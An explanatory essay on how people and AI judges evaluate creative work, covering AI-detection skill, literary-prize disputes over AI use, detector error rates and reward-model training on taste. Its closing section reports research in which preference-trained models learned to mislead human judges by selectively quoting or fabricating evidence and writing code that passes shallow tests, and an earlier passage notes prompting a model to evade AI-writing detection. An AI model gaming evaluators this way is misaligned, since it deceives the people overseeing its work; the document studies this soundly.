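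These interviews are good evidence that the writers were distressed, but weak evidence that they had judged badly. They received only pairs in which the AI excerpt had won, so nothing reminded them of the many times they had chosen the human one. Choosing a well-made AI excerpt is a mistake only if the task was to find the human one. One writer said "you want to always be picking the person", but that is a different task from picking the better excerpt.

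One writer who judged the excerpts worried about having looked mainly for readability, and so having chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique". Another said that when readers judge short pieces out of context, they often go with their first reaction and prefer whatever seems smoother. If they are right, even experts partly rewarded ease of reading, which critics fault general readers for doing. But both writers said this only after learning who had written the excerpts, so they may have been looking for a reason to take back their praise.

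Several writers then argued that writing has value apart from the finished text. One described it as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which a writer gives up by letting a machine do the work. Dutton, who sees art as achievement, would probably sympathise. This is a reason to value the act of writing, but the judges had compared only the finished texts.

### Spotting AI is a separate skill

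Skill at recognising AI text doesn't seem to come from literary training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked five freelancers to identify which of 60 short non-fiction articles were AI-generated. Half came from American publications and half were written by GPT-4o. One freelancer, who edited AI-generated text every day, got almost everything right. The other four did little better than chance. They identified 57% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

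Those four included a writer who had used AI only a few times and an author and copywriter who had never used it. Another used AI daily, but not for writing. This suggests that practice with AI prose matters more than practice with prose in general, though four people are too few to establish it.

To find more people like the successful one, the researchers recruited ten freelancers who had edited AI text and tested them on five articles that had fooled most of the first group. Five passed, and four of those did well on the full set. These four joined the successful judge from the first group on a panel that judged 300 articles in all, including some by other models and some that the researchers had altered to avoid detection. The panel's majority vote was wrong on one article.

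The panel's result is remarkable given that its members had no training or feedback, but the researchers had chosen them for their scores. Six of the ten experienced recruits did not score high enough to join, so frequent use of AI does not by itself guarantee a high score.

The skill can also fail when the model changes. One member of the panel caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. This person took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the same person caught none of its articles. The other four did better, partly because they looked for different things, such as stock vocabulary, lists of exactly three items, or quotations that all sounded alike. One noticed that the same names kept appearing. About two-thirds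 of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included someone named Emily or Sarah.

One of the writers Chakrabarty interviewed often edited high-school essays and felt "pretty good" at spotting the AI-generated ones, but found the fine-tuned excerpts "surprising and frightening". Experience with ordinary chatbot prose may not help readers much to recognize the output of a model trained to write like Robinson. This matters to anyone who relies on experienced readers to keep AI work out, as some prize juries do.

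Judges who are good at detecting AI writing can also bring suspicion of it into a blind evaluation, because they can often recognize it without a label. The four unsuccessful freelancers suspected the AI articles only about 5 percentage points more often than the human ones, so a dislike of AI would hardly have affected their comparisons. On the same articles, the panel's gap was 89 points. If its members disliked AI writing, their blind ratings would include nearly the whole label penalty.

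AI judges may have the same problem. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can identify the human or AI author of a text from a single sample. In the Queneau experiment, AI judges favoured passages labelled as human even more than people did. A model that recognises machine writing could show the same bias without a label.

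## How have prize juries fared with entries made, or suspected to be made, by AI?

Prizes show how expert judges behave outside experiments, when they usually assume that people wrote the entries. But prizes aren't designed to test juries, so we often don't know how the winning entry was written. Until we do, we can learn little from the award about how juries treat machine-made work. The best evidence comes from cases where entrants have said how they made their work.

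### Winners made with AI

In 2023, the organiser of a science fiction contest in Jiangsu, China, invited Shen Yang to enter an AI-written story and kept its origin from the judges. The story, "The Land of Machine Memories", won a second prize. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of such cases, reports that AI produced the title, prose, illustrations and pen name over 66 rounds of prompting.

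This was close to a proper blind evaluation, but the contest gave out a lot of prizes. Of roughly 200 entries, 90 won something and 18 shared second prize, so an entry picked at random had about a 45% chance of an award and a 9% chance of a second prize. The judges clearly didn't think the story was among the worst, but its second prize is weak evidence that they thought it was among the best.

The Japanese web novel *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!* won both the grand prize and the readers' choice award in the publisher AlphaPolis's 2025 fantasy contest. The author said that generative AI had produced a large majority of it. AlphaPolis then cancelled the planned book and manga and changed its rules. This is the clearest case of a mostly machine-written work coming first, although the two awards may not be independent judgments if the judges could see how popular the novel was.

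The best-known case in photography is less clear, because the organisers may have known they were rewarding an AI-made picture. In 2023 the German artist Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with a picture of two women, then turned the prize down because he had made the picture with AI. He said he had entered to find out whether competitions were ready for such images. The organisers replied that he had told them about the AI before they announced the winners.

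Other confirmed cases involve much less AI. Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024, first guessed that about 5% of her novel involved ChatGPT, and later said it was about one page out of 143. She used it for the replies of an AI character. We can learn almost nothing from her win about how juries treat machine-written prose.

### A prize that allows AI

The Hoshi award, a Japanese prize for short fiction, lets entrants use AI. According to Yu, the 2026 round drew 2,107 entries, and the organisers classed 491 of them (23%) as partly AI-made. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. If AI-assisted stories were as likely to win as the others, the chance of three or more of the four winners being AI-assisted would be about 4%.

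That looks like a sign that AI helped, but there are other explanations. The 23% covers all the entries, and AI use may have been more common in the general division. People who use AI may also enter more stories, or be better writers to begin with.

The winners had also used AI in very different ways. The grand prize winner had apparently used it only to invent the name of a disease. Another winner had ChatGPT produce initial material, then corrected its confused pronouns and faulty logic and changed the ending. A third said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing". It would be misleading to count all three as wins for machine writing.

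Kamome Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and one of them won a Hoshi prize in 2022. But Ashizawa had written most of the winning story, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026, readers began to accuse the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove", which had won the Caribbean regional prize. One reader ran the story through Pangram, a leading AI detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Pangram's maker then checked every regional winner since 2012. Its paper *AI is writing prize winning fiction* reports that the detector flagged three of the five winners from 2026 and one from 2025.

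The magazine Granta had published the winners for more than ten years but had no part in choosing them. Its publisher, Rausing (2026), showed Nazir's story to Claude, which replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" but that a few passages didn't fit the pattern. She concluded that "perhaps we never will know". A chatbot's opinion is weaker evidence than a detector's score, because nobody has measured how often chatbots are wrong about whether a story like Nazir's was written with AI. Granta has since stopped entering publishing partnerships in which it has no editorial control (Dancey-Downs, *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*).

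Nazir says the story came from childhood memories. He says he wrote six or seven drafts and often dictated to his phone, refining each line before moving on (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026).

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, had not checked for AI use before the award. ThePrint's *Did an AI-written story win the Commonwealth Prize?* quotes the foundation's view that the prize "must operate on the principle of trust". After the accusations, the foundation interviewed all the regional winners and examined their notes, drafts and time-stamped files. It didn't use detectors, partly because of concerns about running writers' unpublished work through them. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, Farook (2026), the foundation's director-general, said it was satisfied that AI had not been used to write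 the winning stories. On July 1 the foundation named Nazir the overall winner.

### The Caine Prize

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 for his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, Vauhini Vara reported in The Atlantic that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost the whole story as AI-generated. The only part it didn't flag was an excerpt from someone else's poem, according to Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*.

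Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his own family's life. He also rejected the suggestion that its differences from his earlier work were suspicious, saying that a writer can change style or improve a great deal in five years. The prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, complained in the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) that the magazine should have investigated for longer. It had contacted her on a Friday and published on the Sunday.

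The prize spent a month reviewing the case. It interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator examined the data in Kundizeza's files. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the prize announced on November 11 that the review had found no evidence that AI had produced the story and that the award stands. There were four drafts, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. For 2027, the prize will require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers and give its judges guidance on raising concerns.

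The Atlantic defended its article in NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (December 5, 2026), pointing out that Pangram classified the stories of all 25 previous winners as entirely human.

Drafts and file histories are hard to weigh against a detector's result. They support an author's account by showing that someone worked on the text over time, but they can't show where every sentence came from. A detector's result is based only on the finished text.

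### The Prix du Roman Fnac

The Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien won France's Prix du Roman Fnac on September 21, 2026, for the novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"). The jury was unusually large, with 400 booksellers and 400 readers who belong to the retailer Fnac's membership scheme, according to Actu Alt Plus' *800 jurés du prix du roman Fnac 2026* (2026). On the day he won, an anonymous social media account accused him of using AI.

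AI detectors gave contradictory results for Thélyson Orélien's novel, and both of its publishers at first stood by him (24matins, *Prix Fnac 2026*, 2026). On September 25 the Goncourt academy, which awards France's most prestigious literary prize, dropped the novel from its longlist, citing plagiarism and presumed AI use (AFP, *L'Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien*, 2026). In October Orélien insisted that a machine hadn't created a single sentence of it.

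Orélien's Quebec publisher, Boréal, then had outside experts examine his working files. They found tags left by AI tools in the metadata of several documents, according to Chauvin (2026), in *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*. On October 21 Boréal stopped reprinting the novel and said it would publish nothing more by him. Orélien has said he used AI for research but not for writing, and has admitted to plagiarism in earlier work.

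The tags are stronger evidence of AI use than a detector score, because they came from the files themselves. But Boréal said it still didn't know how much AI he had used, and a tag doesn't show whether he used a tool to write a chapter or to answer a question about Haiti. The finding also came from a publisher, not Fnac. So we can't conclude from this case that 800 jurors chose a machine-written novel.

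### How often detectors are wrong

When the AI detector Pangram gives a story a score of 88%, it has classified most of the text as AI-written and the rest as human-written. The score is not the probability that the author used AI.

Detectors also vary greatly in quality. *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026) describes a dispute over a Peruvian novel, *Donde el agua trabaja*, which the detector Pangram scored as 99% AI-generated. Its author, David Silva Rojas, denies using AI, and his publisher examined material he provided and upheld the award it had given him. Some of his defenders posted screenshots of a different detector flagging *Frankenstein* as AI-written. AFP had found that this second detector mislabelled human text and then charged users to "humanize" it.

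In Pangram's own recent tests in English, its detector labelled 9 in 100,000 human-written texts as AI (false positives) and 0.37% of AI-written texts as human (false negatives). Tipismana Urbano says outside researchers have confirmed rates in this range. The false-negative rate can be far higher when a model has been trained to imitate an author. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's research, Pangram missed nearly all of the excerpts written by fine-tuned models.

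Even a very low false-positive rate matters when a prize has thousands of entries. If AI wrote a share *p* of them, and the detector catches a share *s* of those but also flags a share *f* of the human ones, then the share of flagged entries that are really human is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

The Commonwealth prize received 7,806 entries in 2026. Suppose AI wrote 1% of them, or 78, and a detector catches almost all of those.

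| False-positive rate | Human writers falsely flagged | Share of flagged entries that are human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009% | 0.7 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 9% |
| 1% | 77 | 50% |

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human stories as AI would produce as many false accusations as true ones. At Pangram's published rate, nearly all the accusations would be correct, but the organisers would still have about an even chance of falsely accusing at least one writer each year. If they disqualified everyone the software flagged at that rate, about seven innocent people would lose their chance of a prize over ten years.

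The same arithmetic makes the Commonwealth dispute harder to attribute to chance. Pangram flagged four of the about 75 regional winners since 2012. At a false-positive rate of 0.009%, the chance of even one false alarm among 75 human-written stories is less than 1%. Either some of the winning stories contain AI text or the detector makes far more mistakes on this kind of writing than its published rate suggests. The foundation's review supports the second explanation for the three stories from 2026.

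Checking more work by the same author doesn't settle the question either. Pangram also attributed to AI most of Silva Rojas's interview answers, an essay about how he writes, and the post in which he denied using AI. He may use AI for everything, or his natural style may resemble a chatbot's. In the second case, the detector will tend to make the same mistake every time, so the four flags aren't independent evidence.

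### Whether detectors are biased

In 2023, a Stanford study found that many detectors regularly misclassified writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) cites this study as a reason to distrust the accusations against Commonwealth writers. But the study predates the detector Pangram, and according to NPR, most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English.

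That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the disputed stories aren't learners' essays. Many Trinidadians and Zimbabweans have spoken English since childhood, in varieties that a test of non-native writers wouldn't cover. The error rate can also be high for a small group even when the average is low. Suppose 500 of 100,000 test documents are in Caribbean English and all nine false positives are among them. The overall rate is 0.009%, but the rate for the Caribbean English documents is 1.8%.

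The Atlantic's comparison with earlier Caine winners is a reasonable check for this, since their stories are also African literary fiction. It suggests that Pangram doesn't routinely flag such fiction, but 25 stories are too few to show that errors are rare. If the detector wrongly flagged one in ten such stories, it would still get all 25 right about 7% of the time.

The choice of whose work to check can also introduce bias. NPR notes that all the authors accused in this year's prize scandals were nonwhite, and Wakatama calls the pattern racism. Even a perfect detector would produce a skewed list of offenders if people used it mainly on African and Caribbean writers. To rule this out, someone would have to check the winners of many prizes by the same method. Pangram checked the Commonwealth prize's archive this way, but not prizes with mostly white winners.

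### What the awards say about juries

The AlphaPolis novel and Shen's story show that juries can rank mostly machine-made work highly, but not how often they do. If AI won one prize in a hundred, that would mean juries were treating its work like any other if it wrote one entry in a hundred, but rejecting most of it if it wrote twenty. Apart from Hoshi, these prizes have no reliable count of their AI entries, and even Hoshi's count may miss people who didn't declare using AI.

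The known cases are also a biased sample. People scrutinise winners and seldom look at the stories that lost, so rejected AI entries go unnoticed and juries look easier to fool than they are. But some winners may have used AI without anyone finding out, which has the opposite effect.

A win may also depend more on how a prize sorts its entries than on what its experts value. Kejera, a former Commonwealth finalist, says first readers are often volunteers who read hundreds of stories in a short time, and so favour ones whose scope they can grasp quickly. This may help clear, fluent prose, much as the general readers in the poetry experiment preferred ChatGPT's plain verse. At least seven people read each winning Commonwealth story, but by then the first readers had eliminated most of the other entries.

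A jury that gives first prize to a machine's story has misjudged quality only if another entry was better. Critics of "The Serpent in the Grove" mocked the line "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men", while the chair of the judges called the story poetic and deeply moving. They would still disagree about that line if everyone accepted that Nazir wrote the story.

A prize could measure how juries treat AI work by repeating the Jiangsu experiment on a larger scale. The organisers would secretly add perhaps fifty AI stories to several thousand entries, track how far each one got, and withdraw any that reached the shortlist so that no real writer lost a place. They would also need to keep the first readers' scores, because most of the fifty might never reach the jury.

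## What does a model learn when it is trained on judgments of taste?

When an AI company collects verdicts on poems or pictures, it uses them to change what its model produces for everyone. A mistake that many judges share can therefore affect all of the model's later work, whereas a jury's verdict decides only who wins one prize.

### From choices to a score

Most reward models rely on the formula behind the ranking of Suno and Udio, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Instead of giving one score to each music generator, a reward model gives a score, *r*, to each text or picture. The formula assumes that the chance of a judge picking work A over work B depends only on the difference between their scores:

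1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Mathematicians call this the logistic function of the difference.

If A and B have equal scores, judges are equally likely to pick either. If A's score is 1.39 higher, judges will pick A 80% of the time, and if it is 2.94 higher, 95% of the time. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on differences in score.

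The reward model learns the scores from people's choices. Each time a judge picks A over B, training raises A's score relative to B's, and the change is larger if the model had given that choice a low probability. Suppose judges pick A in 80 of 100 comparisons. Once A's score is 1.39 above B's, each choice of A widens the gap by 0.2 units and each choice of B narrows it by 0.8. The 80 increases and the 20 decreases each total 16 units, so the gap stops changing.

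Companies rarely have a hundred people compare the same two poems. But the reward model is a neural network that takes the text of each poem as input, so it can learn what the winning poems have in common. If rhymed poems win most of their comparisons, it will also give high scores to rhymed poems that nobody has judged.

The company then trains the writing model to produce work with high scores. As Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verbalized Sampling*, the usual target is the highest average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training reached that target exactly, the chance of the model producing a particular work would be proportional to

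*p* × *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>,

where *p* is the chance that the starting model would have produced it and *β* is the strength of the penalty. The table shows what happens to a model that starts out equally likely to write poem A or poem B.

| Penalty (*β*) | Share of poems that are A if 80% of choices favour it | Share that are A if 62% of choices favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 73% |
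| 0.1 | Over 99.99% | 99% |

With a weak penalty, the trained model almost never writes the less popular poem, even though the reward model has correctly learned that many judges prefer it.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose judges would pick the better of two poems 80% of the time, but tiredness and stray clicks flip 30% of their choices at random. The better poem then wins 62% of the comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The gap between the poems' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but the better poem still scores higher, as it would if any share of choices below half were flipped at random.

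Suppose nobody clicks by mistake, but judges add a bonus for how easy a poem is to read. One poem has a quality of 2 and an ease of 0, and the other has a quality of 1 and an ease of 1.5. On quality alone, the first would win 73% of the time. With the bonus, the scores are 2 and 2.5, so the worse poem wins 62% of the time.

| | One judge picks the better poem | Most of 11 judges do | Most of 101 judges do |
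|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of choices flipped at random | 62% | 80% | 99% |
| Bonus for ease | 38% | 20% | 1% |

Adding judges solves the first problem but makes the second worse. In both cases the company sees one poem win 62% of the time, and it can't tell from the choices alone whether that poem is better.

The second example assumes that ease isn't part of quality. If the company only wants to predict what people will choose on a first reading, 2.5 is the right score for the easier poem. The bonus for ease is a mistake if the company wants to know which poem people would value after knowing it for a long time, which was Hume's test.

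### When judges want different things

Pooling judges' choices can also go wrong even when no judge has made a mistake. For example, half the judges might love a rhymed poem, the other half might love a free-verse poem, and both halves might find a third poem acceptable.

| Score given by | Rhyme lovers | Free verse lovers |
|---|---|---|
| Rhymed poem | 2 | −2 |
| Free verse poem | −2 | 2 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 |

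Each group would choose its favourite over the compromise 82% of the time, but would choose the compromise over the other group's favourite 92% of the time. In the pooled data, the compromise therefore wins 55% of the time against either poem. A reward model that learned one score per poem would score the compromise highest. With *β* at 0.1, the trained model would write it about 81% of the time, though it is neither group's favourite. The reward model would also give the rhymed and free verse poems equal scores, as it would if raters had no preference between them.

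Such divisions may be common, since general readers agree so little about literary prose. To study them, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared with about three in many datasets. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and for some pairs their choices were split almost evenly among the options.

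The researchers also had 25 people rate each of 750 single answers, then compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models. The scores matched the ratings less well when raters disagreed or the answers were similar in quality. Some of that drop was inevitable, because there is little difference to predict between answers with nearly the same average rating. But a reward model that gives very different scores to equally good answers will still push the writing model towards the higher-scoring ones.

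Averaging ratings can also hide disagreement. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores pictures from 1 to 10, in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. The non-profit LAION used the predictor to select pictures for a dataset, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on that dataset. The predictor therefore influenced what the generator learned before anyone compared the pictures it produced.

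About 60% of the predictor's training pictures came from a photography competition website, where each had about 210 votes on average. The researchers who collected these votes kept the full spread for each photograph, and found that photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional. LAION trained its predictor only on the averages, so a photograph that everyone rates 6 gets the same training score as one that half the voters rate 10 and the other half rate 2.

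Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt and used a score of 6.5 as the threshold for high quality, as other researchers often do. Of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, 208 reached that threshold, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

Averaging can't explain all of this. The predictor was trained mostly on ratings of photographs, which may be why realistic paintings score well. The rest of the ratings came from a small group of AI enthusiasts, and 50 volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings in one of the datasets. LAION's founder also used his own taste to decide how to combine the datasets. The same method might have produced quite different scores with a different panel.

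### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) traced one bias from human judges to new pictures. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and to rate how attractive each face was. They told the participants that AI had generated all the faces, though half were real photographs.

The researchers compared only the photographs, so that flaws in the AI pictures would not affect the results. People tended to rank a photograph higher if they found the face more attractive, even when they were asked to judge image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. The researchers assumed that the photographs were equally good, but good lighting can both improve a photograph and make the face in it more attractive, so part of the link may reflect real differences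 in quality.

This bias could distort the leaderboards that rank image generators by users' choices between two pictures. These leaderboards often use Elo ratings, which apply the Bradley-Terry formula on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The researchers used participants' rankings to simulate a contest between the less attractive photographs and the more attractive AI faces. The AI faces led by about 124 points, enough to win 67% of comparisons.

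In a second simulation, the photographs showed the more attractive faces and led by only 12 points. But the difference in attractiveness was also smaller, about 10 points on a 100-point scale instead of 34. If each point of attractiveness changes the lead by the same amount, the two results imply that AI faces would lead equally attractive photographs by about 19 points. Attractiveness would then account for most of the AI faces' 124-point lead in the first simulation.

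Next, the researchers edited 100 photographs of faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, and scored the results with five reward models trained on human preferences. In four of them, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. Its developers had told judges to consider fidelity, harmlessness and how well the picture matched the request, which may be why it is less biased toward attractive faces.

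Optimising for these scores can override what the user asked for. When the researchers asked the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", another model rated the results 0.15 for attractiveness on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds of adjustments that raised the score from one of the biased reward models, the average attractiveness rating was 0.87.

The researchers could remove much of the bias by estimating how attractive each face was and correcting the score for it. In one case this reduced the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. But the method only works for a bias that someone has already identified and can measure. Removing the bias also isn't always right, since many people who ask for a portrait would be happy to get an attractive face.

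### A bonus for the typical

*Verbalized Sampling* argues that judges of text give a similar bonus to typical writing. It measures how typical a text is by how probable a language model finds it before any preference-based training. The reward is then

quality + *α* × log(*p*),

where *p* is that probability and *α* is the size of the bonus.

To test this, the researchers used a collection of answers that people had rated for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In the 6,874 pairs where both answers had the same correctness rating, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The researchers estimated *α* at 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

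The judges may still have been right, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and familiar wording may make an answer more useful. Correctness is also a poor measure of a poem's quality, so the size of the bonus could be quite different for poems.

Whatever its cause, the bonus reduces variety. With the training target above, the chance of the trained model producing a text becomes proportional to

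*p*<sup>*γ*</sup> × *e*<sup>quality/*β*</sup>, where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*.

If two jokes are equally good, the second part is the same for both, so only *p*<sup>*γ*</sup> affects which one the model tells. Suppose the starting model tells one of them 60% of the time and the other 40%. If *γ* is 5, the trained model will tell the first one 88% of the time. In the paper's illustration, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time.

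The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't penalize repetition, because it scores each work separately. A joke gets the same score no matter how many times the model has already told it.

Preference-based training seems to change which joke a model tells first more than the range of jokes it can tell. When the researchers asked models for several answers along with the probability of each, the models' creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

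*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites more direct evidence on when the variety disappears. Liu compared stages of training and found that fine-tuning on examples preserved variety, but a common form of preference-based training then reduced it.

### Whether different models write the same thing

Models from different companies may also produce similar work. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that most answers compared time to a river and a smaller group to a weaver. They also used software to score how similar texts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of the open-ended requests they tested, a single model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the model Qwen produced the same motto for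 a self-help page, word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found several problems with this evidence. Jiang's team had compared the similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to score low. When Schaeffer's team compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, between 20% and 32% of the pairs also scored above 0.8. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

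But they still found evidence of sameness. Jiang's pairs passed 0.8 in similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer's team asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Neither team asked people the same question, so it isn't clear whether that share is unusual. Comparing time to a river is very old, and 750 people might often do it too.

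The cause is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether preference-based training caused the sameness, and companies that train on much of the same text could end up with similar models anyway.

### How well reward models judge stories

*StoryAlign* tested whether reward models and AI judges could pick the preferred story out of four. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o, chose correctly 66.3% of the time, but some reward models did worse than guessing, and one scored 14.9%. Like the poetry readers who took ChatGPT's poems for human ones, that model must have been following a misleading cue.

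GPT-4o picked the preferred story more often when the stories differed mainly in fluency (73%) than in creativity (64%). The existing models also did much worse when the preferred story was by a human, which suggests that they favour machine-written stories. A reward model trained on story preferences did better overall, at 75.0%. However, language models produced most of the initial rankings, which people then checked, so the "preferred" story may partly reflect AI judgments.

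Reward models can also learn superficial preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes how they give disproportionately high scores to long answers and lists, and links such biases to patterns in the training data. According to the paper, the usual training process magnifies these biases.

### When the score rises and the quality doesn't

Over-optimisation happens when a model's reward score keeps rising while the quality of its work stalls or falls. In the example of the ease bonus, suppose the writing model can make a poem easier to read, but each extra point of ease lowers the poem's quality by half a point. Every such change raises the score by half a point. A poem with a quality of 2 and an ease of 0 starts with a score of 2. After four changes, its quality is 0, its ease is 4 and its score is 4.

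Even random errors can mislead a company that selects for high scores. Suppose a model writes many poems and the company keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward model's errors vary as much as the poems' quality does, on average half of the winning poem's lead over the mean score is error. Hiring more judges reduces random errors in the data, but a finished reward model repeats any that remain each time it scores the same poem.

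Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied this with stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a large AI judge, called Gold, on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. Gold agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. They then trained smaller judges to copy Gold's choices. Finally, they had a writing model produce two stories for each prompt, let a small judge pick the winner, and trained the writing model on the result. Throughout this training, they used Gold's comparisons to track the stories' Elo rating.

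In one run, the small judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The writing model's Gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end. On the usual Elo scale, Gold would pick a story from the peak over one from the end about 85% of the time. A writing model trained with an off-the-shelf judge, which had not been trained to copy Gold, finished slightly higher, at 542.

Training with a more accurate judge didn't always produce a better writing model. The researchers saved copies of a small judge at several stages of its training. A copy that agreed with Gold 79.2% of the time produced a better writing model than a later copy that agreed 82.3% of the time. The researchers had measured both figures on stories by people, but the judge then had to compare stories from a model that changed as it trained. A company that picks its reward model by accuracy on a fixed test could therefore pick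 one that produces a worse writing model.

The writing model's stories also got high ratings despite being repetitive. In another run, 94% of them had the same opening line when the model's Gold rating peaked. Gold compared stories two at a time, so it could not detect repetition across the full set.

The study's main limitation is that Gold is itself a model. No human raters read the stories, so the fall from 803 to 501 may reflect a decline in quality or only a shift away from the kind of story Gold scores highly. Gold's 79% agreement with Reddit votes was measured on stories written by people, so it doesn't show that Gold can judge the strange stories a heavily trained model may produce. The votes are also open to the kind of social influence that shaped the Music Lab's hits.

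The researchers asked a second AI judge to compare stories from writing models trained with two kinds of small judge. In 42 of 80 cases, it preferred the story from the kind of model that Gold had favoured, which is too close to half to confirm Gold's ranking. That check didn't cover the fall in the first run, and the second judge came from the same family of models as Gold.

### What preference training improves

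Training on taste does not necessarily make writing worse overall. In Li, Lei and colleagues' *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a reward model partly on more than 4,000 choices that professional screenwriters made between stories. The model then matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model. The two models also differed in other ways, however, including that the better one wrote an analysis of both stories before choosing.

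The researchers used the better reward model to train a story-writing model, and people compared its stories with those it wrote before this training. They preferred the new stories 72.4% of the time and the old ones 17.5%, with the rest tied. They also preferred the new stories to those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 59.1% to 25.4%.

So a reward model that disagrees with experts almost a third of the time can still be useful. We would expect this from the example of random flips, as long as most of the errors are not biased in the same direction. The result is also more convincing than a rising reward score, because people judged the finished stories.

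But they compared stories for one prompt at a time, so the test doesn't show whether the new stories had become more alike. The stories may have improved individually but become duller as a collection, though a reader who asks for only one story would be no worse off.

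## How can people supervise AI work whose quality cannot be checked?

Preference-based training can make a model's bad work more convincing. This could happen with poems too, but nothing would show that a reader was wrong to approve a bad one. Questions with an answer key are a good place to look for the problem, because anyone with the key can count the wrong answers that readers approve.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks to test whether preference-based training teaches models to mislead people. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The judges saw work from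 before and after the training without knowing which was which.

Training raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised the share of work that was correct, so the judges made more mistakes.

| Task | What training rewarded | Judges wrong before training | Judges wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Arguments like those that had convinced people | 42.9% | 58.5% |
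| Passages | Answers like those that chatbot users had preferred | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than random guessing. The trained models had learned to quote evidence selectively or make it up, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests judges tend to run.

The models were small even for 2024, and the judges had little time, so the effect could be smaller with current models and judges who have more time. The programming reward also only imitated the students' habits, because the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. But whenever some wrong answers convince people, training on what convinces people will favour those answers.

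A model could learn in the same way to write poems that impress people who read them for three minutes. Its approval ratings would rise, and the company would have no answer key to show that the poems hadn't improved. People also produced the key for the passages, but each question had three to five readers with no time limit. The closest equivalent for a poem is Hume's judge, who has known it for a long time. But two readers who have each known a poem for a year may still disagree about it, and they can't look up the answer in a passage.

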